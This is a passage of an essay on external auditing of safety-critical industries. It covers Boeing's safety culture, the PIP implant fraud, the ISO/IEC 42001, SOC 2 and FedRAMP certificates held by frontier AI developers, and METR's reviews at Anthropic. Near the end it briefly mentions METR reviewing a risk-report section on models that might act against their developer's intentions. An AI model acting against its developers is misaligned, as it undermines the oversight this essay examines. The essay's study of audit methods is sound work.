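After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing managed safety. The panel, whose members included safety specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

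Boeing's safety management procedures reflected the frameworks of the FAA and of ICAO, the United Nations body that sets international aviation standards, and in 2020 the FAA formally accepted the system as meeting the intent of both. But the panel concluded that Boeing had written the documents mainly to comply with those requirements, and that they did not help an average employee understand their own part in the system. Boeing also kept changing the documents. It revised its main safety manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the revision only as "Major Rewrite".

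Cantwell's *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2024), a transcript from the senator who chaired the hearing, includes testimony about safety awareness at the company. Javier de Luis, a panel member whose sister died in one of the crashes, said that when the panel asked workers which safety measure they were working towards, they did not know what that meant, though they knew their production targets. Another member, Tracy Dillinger of NASA, said that 95% of respondents to one survey could not name the company's chief of safety.

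Boeing launched a confidential reporting system, Speak Up, in 2019, but many employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those informal reports. In some cases, a manager who set an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's complaint.

Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, which has more than 1,000 members, to separate it from the people designing the aircraft. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel asked for data showing whether the changes had worked, but Boeing did not provide any. Boeing could count how many employees had completed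 safety training but could not tell how many had understood it.

Executive pay is another indicator, because it shows how much a company rewards safety compared with its other aims. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022.

Some of the decline had taken decades. Boeing's specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, worked closely together in the Seattle area and set the standard for the industry when the company developed the 757 and 767. Their influence then weakened as Boeing reorganised, cut staff, dispersed its experts and moved its headquarters. Each of these decisions could have been safe on its own, and an annual audit might have found little change from the year before. MCAS depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react, the kind of assumption human factors specialists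 are trained to question.

The panel reviewed only Boeing, so it could not show whether employees at other manufacturers were less confused or less afraid. Its methods were mostly qualitative, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But a briefing from lawyers would probably make employees more guarded, so it is unlikely to explain so many complaints.

The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). FAA staff told the panel that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own delegates, without consulting either.

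### The door plug, and Boeing's powers today

In January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, the door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. No one died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug so that others could make repairs, and that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but no one made one, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts. The board also found the FAA's oversight of these procedures ineffective, as Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports.

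The FAA's own inspectors, not Boeing's delegates, had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, because the FAA had taken over that task from Boeing in 2019 for every 737 MAX. Withdrawing a delegated power removes a conflict of interest, but government inspectors at the end of a production line can still miss a mistake that workers made earlier and did not record.

DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's methods for finding and fixing production problems "not effective". According to AIN (2024), the FAA did not use data to choose what to audit, and did not require its inspectors to review the checks that show whether a new part matches its approved design.

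After the accident the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency has since raised the limit in steps to 47. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. FAA (2025) announced a limited delegation that let Boeing again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, in alternate weeks with the FAA. After eight months of data, FAA officials found that the two sides were reporting comparable production quality, and Boeing regained responsibility for issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026.

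The alternating weeks were a sensible test, similar to an experiment. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, they should have reported fewer faults than the FAA on aircraft from the same factories. But they knew the FAA was comparing them, and may behave differently now that it has stopped. The comparison also worked best for common faults. Missing bolts behind a cabin wall are so rare that eight months might have passed without either side finding a case.

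The FAA has been more cautious about design. When it certified the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026). It had previously relied too heavily on Boeing in these areas.

The inspector general opened another audit in November 2026, of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. Boeing is struggling to increase 737 MAX production from 42 aircraft a month to 47, and plans to cut its commercial workforce by about 2,500 people, or 5%. The expert panel had already warned that Boeing was not replacing the experienced delegates who were leaving, though the cuts may do no harm.

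### PIP's implants and the certificate behind them

PIP deliberately deceived its certifier. The company, based in La Seyne-sur-Mer in the south of France, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Its documents stated that it filled the implants with a medical-grade gel from NuSil, an American supplier, but in most of them it used a much cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

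Under EU law at the time, a manufacturer could not sell medical devices without involving a "notified body", a private organisation that a national government had authorised to assess them. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which certified PIP's quality system from 1997.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told employees to hide the unapproved gel from the auditors. The auditors never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

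Surgeons eventually noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the unapproved gel at the factory, and the regulator took the implants off the market. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women in France to have theirs removed as a precaution. A court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

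From 2003 breast implants were in the EU's highest risk class, so TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, had to examine a file describing their design as well as the company. The file described an acceptable implant, but PIP was making a different one. TÜV Rheinland had approved both the company and its product on paper, and no one checked whether PIP was making the approved design. The failure was therefore not simply that the company was certified when its product should have been.

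### What the certifier had to inspect

PIP went bankrupt, so many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She argued that the auditors could have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law had required of the auditors.

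In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. The directive required the body to assess the quality system, examine the design file and inspect the factory periodically, and allowed it to make unannounced visits and test products.

Once there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, the duty became stricter, and the notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from one.

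A certifier had to investigate when it had grounds for suspicion, but it was less likely to find any if it never looked at the records. A less thorough certifier could therefore end up with fewer legal duties.

National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because the lower courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV Rheinland investigate further. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held the certifier liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

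This kind of liability gives a certifier a reason to be more careful, which partly offsets its interest in keeping the manufacturer as a client. But the women in the Toulon case waited more than a decade for the Paris ruling after the fraud came to light. Someone suing an AI developer's certifier would also have to show what a competent auditor should have noticed, which would be difficult without agreed audit methods.

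The EU has since closed much of the gap for medical devices. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and check that a manufacturer's purchases of critical materials match the quantity of finished products. A 2017 regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, and requires auditors to test samples from production or during manufacturing.

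### Which audits could have found each problem

An auditor can catch a fraud like PIP's simply by comparing purchases with output, without understanding silicone chemistry or getting anyone to confess. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs three tonnes. If its invoices show that it bought only one tonne of approved gel, at least two-thirds of the gel must have come from somewhere else, unless the factory had a large stock left over.

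Testing the implants would also have worked well. If three-quarters of a manufacturer's implants contain the wrong gel, an auditor who tests three at random has a 98% chance of picking at least one faulty implant. If each announced visit has only a 2% chance of exposing the fraud, eight visits have about a 15% chance. The auditor must choose the samples, though, because a dishonest manufacturer would hand over three good ones.

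Neither method would have revealed the flaw in MCAS, because Boeing built the software as designed and the design was dangerous. Someone independent needed to question the assumptions about pilots and the reliance on one sensor, and to do so again after Boeing made the software more powerful. Interviews could then have shown why Boeing's staff were not raising these questions effectively with the FAA.

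| Method | Boeing | PIP |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the company's procedures | Unlikely to help, since they matched the international framework | Unlikely to help, since they described the approved gel |
| Confidential interviews with staff | Likely to reveal confusion and fear of retaliation | Might work if an employee was willing to expose the fraud |
| Surprise visits and product tests | Could find missing bolts or a broken alert, but not the flaw in MCAS's design | Very likely to reveal the wrong gel |
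| Comparing purchases with output | Little use | Very likely to reveal the shortfall, if the invoices were genuine |
| Independent review of the design and later changes | The best chance of finding the flaw in MCAS | Little use, because the design on paper was acceptable |

People at Boeing also withheld information, but the company's decline mostly took place in the open, through reorganisations and departures that employees could describe to anyone who asked. An auditor looking for this kind of change needs time, access to staff at every level and records going back several years. At PIP, an auditor would probably have learned more from a day with the invoices than from months of discussing safety culture with managers who were lying.

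An AI developer could decline as Boeing did or deceive its auditor as PIP did, so an auditor would need ways to detect both. Some of the lessons from PIP are easy to apply to software. An auditor can compare the digital fingerprint of the model on a developer's servers with that of the model the testers examined, and a mismatch would show that the files differ. The auditor can also check the developer's list of training runs against its computing bills, much as the Commission wanted auditors to check purchases of gel. These methods depend on records that the developer has not falsified, so an auditor would do better to get the bills from the cloud provider.

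## The ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP certificates that frontier developers hold

Frontier developers already hold certificates from outside bodies, mostly because business and government customers ask for them. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and SOC 2 covers how it protects customers' data. FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. Under each scheme, assessors can examine only what the company puts forward, which has mostly been its commercial products.

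### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge, according to CEPA, a policy think tank. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by BDO, an accounting firm that sells help with certification, adds that the company must assess the impact of its AI systems and hold regular internal audits and management reviews.

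The company chooses the scope of its certification. BDO explains that some companies include all their AI services from the start, while others begin with a core set and add more later. Only some include the AI that their own staff use, usually because a customer or other stakeholder requires it.

The company also chooses its controls. The standard lists controls, and the company writes a "statement of applicability" recording which ones it uses and why it left out the rest. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could both meet the standard while one took far greater risks than the other.

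A certification body then audits the company in two stages. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second stage, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. If a developer's policy requires an impact assessment before every launch, for example, auditors would check the policy in the first stage and look for completed assessments in the second. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* notes that the certificates run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A developer that released a model every four months would release three between audits.

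### What the auditors have to know

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, about six months before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the bodies that issue these certificates. Anthropic (2025) named its certifier as Schellman, which the American accreditation body ANAB had already accredited. Schellman may have audited Anthropic thoroughly, but ISO had not yet published rules on what an auditor of AI management needs to know.

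ISO's new rules for auditors are fairly modest. Each auditor must have a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and some recent experience of auditing management systems. An audit team must collectively understand risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and information security. It does not have to know how to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities, which is a specialised skill even among AI researchers.

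The leader of an audit team normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had that when ISO published the rules in 2025, so experience of three information security audits can take its place until the end of 2027. Until then, the person leading an audit of a frontier developer might have learned the job on information security audits.

ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It also needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' revenue, so certifying the largest developers could require a great deal of cover. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false readings.

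Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the client adequately without it. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access. A developer can therefore obtain a certificate without showing the auditors everything.

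The rules also require the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used, so a customer can ask for that document and see which controls the company left out. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. A reader could not tell from either item whether the company had withheld material.

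### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over customer data, so it is not strictly a certificate. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, runs the scheme. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* explains that a report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which is roughly whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The company describes its controls and the system it wants examined, and the accountant tests those controls.

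A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is more demanding because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest Type 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers every subject except processing integrity. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, leaving no gap between the two.

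Accountants usually test a sample of events, so they are more likely to find frequent failures than rare ones. Suppose a developer requires a second engineer to approve every change to its service, and the accountant checks 25 changes from the year. If engineers skipped the approval 10% of the time, the sample would have only about a 7% chance of containing no unapproved changes. If they skipped it 2% of the time, that chance would be about 60%. A single unapproved change to the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons could matter more than all the others, and the accountant would probably miss it.

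Only people who know enough about the system to understand a SOC 2 report may read it. In practice, these are mostly customers and their advisers. The report contains much more detail than an ISO certificate, including the accountant's tests and their results. The public usually learns only that the report exists.

### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, saves federal agencies from each vetting the same cloud service. Under the traditional route, the provider documents how the service protects data and pays an approved assessor to examine the service. An agency that wants the service then reviews the evidence and decides whether to use the service. FedRAMP staff review the evidence next, and if they authorise the service, other agencies can rely on their review. Services can qualify at a Low, Moderate or High level, depending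 on how much harm a breach would do.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a faster route to authorisation called 20x in March 2025. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a move towards "Key Security Indicators", automated checks and continuing visibility into how a provider operates its service. Automated checks could detect drift better than a yearly visit. A program can confirm every hour that a database is encrypted, though it could not judge whether a safety review was serious.

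In August 2025 FedRAMP gave priority to conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a service had to offer features such as single sign-on, keep each customer's data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. None of the criteria in FedRAMP (2025) concerned what the models could do if misused. The first service on FedRAMP's list of prioritised services was ChatGPT Enterprise.

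OpenAI received FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorisation in April 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Agencies could then use its most powerful models of the time, including GPT-5.5, in an authorised environment. The authorisation covers the cloud service, so it is mainly evidence about how OpenAI protects the government's data. A more dangerous model could run on the same servers with the same encryption and access controls.

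### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold

The developers' own pages give the best public account of what their certificates cover. Anthropic lists its certificates under its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and deals with its consumer products separately. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table of eight business products. Six are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 27701 (privacy). The other two, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence (a service for running voice and chat agents), are in scope for only two of the three. The table does not include the free and paid versions of ChatGPT for individuals.

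In the table below, the date of Anthropic's certificate under TX-RAMP, Texas's equivalent of FedRAMP, comes from *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026) by Carahsoft, a software reseller. A dash means that the developer's summary gives neither an issuer nor a date.

| Developer | Certificate or report | Stated coverage | Issuer and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | Its AI management system; listed under commercial products | Schellman, January 2025 |
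| Anthropic | ISO 27001; SOC 2 Types 1 and 2 | Commercial products | — |
| Anthropic | TX-RAMP Level 2 | Claude services, including the API | Texas, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 | At least six products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex | In OpenAI's table of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | Products in the same table | Period from July 2025 to June 2026 |
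| OpenAI | FedRAMP 20x Moderate | ChatGPT Enterprise and the API | FedRAMP, April 2026 |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | — |

The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, in an entry dated October 2025. If the certificate follows the usual three-year cycle, Anthropic will need a full new audit by about January 2028.

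### Whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Public sources disagree about whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the main certificate for AI management. CEPA lists OpenAI among the holders, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IBM. The *OpenAI* page on StackPosture, an unofficial tracker of software companies' certificates, also marks the certificate as verified, based on a visit to OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. But Efros, another unofficial tracker, reported that OpenAI had no such certificate as of May 2026.

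OpenAI's own pages do not support its having obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate between those two dates, though it could have. Its compliance table of 28 July has no column for the standard. Its trust portal and its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* both name four ISO standards, all on security or privacy. The registry that lists Anthropic's certificate also has an entry for OpenAI's business products, but that entry is a self-assessment, which OpenAI last updated in June 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu*, 2024).

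This evidence is not conclusive, because the compliance table also omits two cloud security standards that the trust portal says OpenAI meets. Still, a company would normally advertise a certificate like this one, so it is safer to treat the claim as unconfirmed until OpenAI does.

Some of the confusion may come from Microsoft, which holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives businesses access to many companies' models. Microsoft says a firm called Mastermind issued the certificate. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* notes that the service includes OpenAI's models. Mastermind audited how Microsoft manages the service, so the certificate is not evidence of how OpenAI trained those models, but a customer could easily conclude that it covers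 OpenAI.

Two trackers and a think tank disagreed on whether one of the world's best-known AI companies holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A reader can settle such questions by asking for the certificate or by searching the public database of accredited certificates that Google points its customers to.

### What the scopes leave out

None of the coverage statements from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google mentions training new models, testing them for dangerous capabilities or using them internally before release, which are the riskiest parts of a frontier developer's work. They also don't mention the frontier safety policy that most developers have, which sets out what the company will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

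This is unsurprising for SOC 2 and FedRAMP, which exist to protect customers' data. Carahsoft describes Claude as running in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", which means the computers that serve customers. That would not normally include the clusters where researchers train the next model. If thieves stole an unreleased model's weights from a research cluster, a SOC 2 report on the production environment could still be entirely accurate.

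ISO/IEC 42001 could cover much more, because it applies to organisations that develop AI as well as those that sell it. Anthropic says its certificate independently validates its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, which includes policies on how it designs, develops and deploys its systems. The auditors may well have examined some of the work behind the Claude models, but Anthropic's announcement does not quote the certificate's scope statement. It says the certificate "builds on" existing work, including the company's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It does not say that Schellman checked whether Anthropic follows that policy.

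Google lists two business platforms and an app, but not Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models. The certificate could cover some of DeepMind's work if the auditors examined the development behind the Gemini app, but an outsider cannot assume that they did.

IBM's ISO 42001 certificate covers the management system behind its Granite language models, as Gauthier and Leist describe in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. This shows that a company can put its models in scope, so developers that leave model development out of their scope statements do so by choice.

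Certifying internal use is also optional. BDO says that formal certification is less common for AI services that a company uses only internally. Customers are unlikely to object if a developer leaves out an internal model, because they cannot buy it and their contracts do not mention it.

### Template reports and SOC 2

The accounting profession, which issues SOC 2 reports, has become worried about the quality of some of them. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that automatically collect audit evidence, and some promise a report within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so they refer clients to firms that can. A February 2026 article in the *Journal of Accountancy* describes networks of accounting firms, often small, that sign large numbers of reports.

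Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from some of these firms would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman sells slower and more expensive audits, so it has a commercial reason to criticise cheap ones, but the AICPA has since acted on the same concern. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, some firms were relying too heavily on the vendors' platforms without using their own judgement. In May 2026 the AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across different clients. Audits with these faults count as "nonconforming", meaning they do not meet professional standards.

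The AICPA told reviewers that examining a single audit is often not enough. If they suspect a problem, they should compare several audits, often about five, led by different partners. A template report can look reasonable until someone compares it with another. A customer usually sees only one company's report, and limits on who may read the reports make comparison harder.

Peer reviewers mostly compare files, whereas the teams in Gujarat rechecked auditors' readings. Comparing files will expose a lazy auditor more easily than it will reveal that a client lied to a careful one.

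The best-known dispute concerns Delve, a start-up that offered to automate compliance and had been valued at $300 million. According to Inc., anonymous reports accused it of producing identical audit reports and fabricating evidence that its clients had security controls. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company. The accusations remain unproven, and the clients that Inc. names as leaving are younger software companies, not frontier developers.

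This reporting contains no evidence that OpenAI's or Anthropic's SOC 2 reports are templates. Large developers have demanding customers who would probably notice a template. But SOC 2 reports vary in how much assurance they provide, so a reader needs to know which firm signed the report and how long it spent on the work.

### How Microsoft's government cloud got through FedRAMP

FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, even though its own reviewers could not establish that the service was secure. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the review from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

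The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft had examined it. FedRAMP's staff then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with just the email service. They never got the detail they wanted. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

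A new team took over in 2024 and got through only two of the many services in the package. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. It did so mainly because several agencies already used the service and a refusal would have disrupted them.

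Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout and fixed problems where possible. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so there was always something missing. Microsoft also points out that each agency makes the final decision about risk, and that providers must keep monitoring and reporting after authorisation. The complaint about standards is partly fair, and AI developers could make it too, because no one has settled what evidence a regulator should expect about a frontier model. But former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

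Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and by the end of the review they depended on it. The NRC was similarly reluctant to shut a nuclear plant that was already running. An AI regulator that let a developer release a model during a long review would probably find it just as hard to refuse approval once hospitals and government offices had built the model into their work.

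The review also provides some evidence about assessors who depend on the company they assess. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell its staff in confidence about problems they were unwilling to put in an official report. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms hired by Microsoft, admitted in confidence that they had struggled to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its official assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. The GSA says that paying the assessor does not create an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. But FedRAMP would have had little need for a confidential channel if the official reports had been complete.

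Other problems involve deceiving the assessor. The Justice Department has charged a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company, with misleading federal agencies about the security of its cloud platform. Prosecutors allege that she told others to hide the true state of the system during demonstrations to assessors, much as PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

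FedRAMP now has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, yet it is issuing authorisations at a record pace. The GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to ensure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. The government therefore does not claim that a service is secure when it grants a FedRAMP authorisation. Agencies have to decide that, and many lack the staff to make that decision well.

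OpenAI was authorised through FedRAMP's newer 20x route, so the GCC High case is not direct evidence about OpenAI's authorisation. The automated checks in 20x might have avoided the five-year argument over diagrams in that case, but the same small staff has to decide whether those checks measure the right things.

### The case for the certificates

CEPA argues that ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI, at a time when governments are struggling to offer an alternative. The European Union, for example, has postponed some of the most demanding parts of its AI law until 2027 and 2028. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. CEPA accepts, however, that the certificate cannot guarantee that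 ChatGPT will be accurate or that no one can misuse Claude.

That structure can be useful. BDO advises companies to list every AI component they build or use, including models from other suppliers, before looking for gaps in how they manage them. A company that had never made such a list might discover systems that no one was responsible for. It would also have to decide in advance who handles an incident. Frontier developers probably had most of these arrangements already, so they may gain less than an ordinary software company.

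The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is too new for long-term studies like those of workplace safety certificates. If it works like the environmental standard ISO 14001, any benefit will depend on how well each company implements it. Companies differ in what they choose to include, so someone comparing developers would learn more from their scope statements and statements of applicability than from knowing that each is certified.

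A better argument for these schemes is that regulators could build on them. ISO/IEC 42006 explains that a certifier of AI products can reuse the results of a management-system audit to avoid repeating tests. European standards bodies have already written a separate quality-management standard to fit the EU's AI law.

To adapt ISO/IEC 42001 for frontier developers, a regulator could start by setting the scope of certification itself instead of letting the company choose it. It could require every certificate to cover training, tests for dangerous capabilities, internal use of unreleased models and the company's own frontier safety policy. The security schemes could also extend to research clusters, where an auditor could use existing methods to check who has access to model weights. Judging a developer's dangerous-capability tests would be harder, and an auditor with one year of AI experience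 would rarely be able to do it. The regulator would have to recruit people who have run such tests, many of whom work for the developers.

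## What outside reviews and incidents show about frontier developers' practice

Developers' certificates reveal little about training, dangerous-capability testing and internal use, so outsiders have to learn about that work in other ways. Researchers have scored developers' published safety policies. A few developers have let outside evaluators study internal data, and OpenAI has disclosed a series of incidents.

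### Ratings of published safety policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frontier safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what safeguards it promises, and who makes and checks its decisions.

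Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve could improve considerably by adopting commitments that others have already made. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis, it would have scored only 39%. This may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still in development.

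Some of the weakest areas were basic ones:

- No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure it.
- Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that no one has yet identified.
- The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

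ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, so a developer could have internal auditors for its certificate while its frontier safety policy gives them no role.

Many of the policies would also be hard to audit, because most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. An auditor could hardly show that a company had broken a promise to pause "as appropriate". Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their policies without clearly explaining why.

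These ratings are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could score well for a well-written policy that it ignored, or badly because it wrote little about its careful testing. The benchmark is also partly the team's own, because one of the study's co-authors helped develop the framework it comes from. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean it does a third of what safety requires.

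### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has also reviewed several developers from the inside. Its work at Anthropic in 2026 ranged from brief reviews of material the company supplied to eleven weeks of working with internal data.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, mainly using information from Anthropic. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the published summary, but METR signed off on the final text.

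In October, METR staff reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report about models that might act against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

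For its November assessment, METR had much deeper access, which Anthropic described as "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took slightly more than half a person-year.

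*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That check would have been a useful measure of the company's priorities, as executive pay was at Boeing.

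METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It roughly estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If METR is right, a developer audited once a year now makes about two years' progress, at the old rate, between audits, so an auditor would have to return more often to keep up as well as before.

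### What Anthropic redacted

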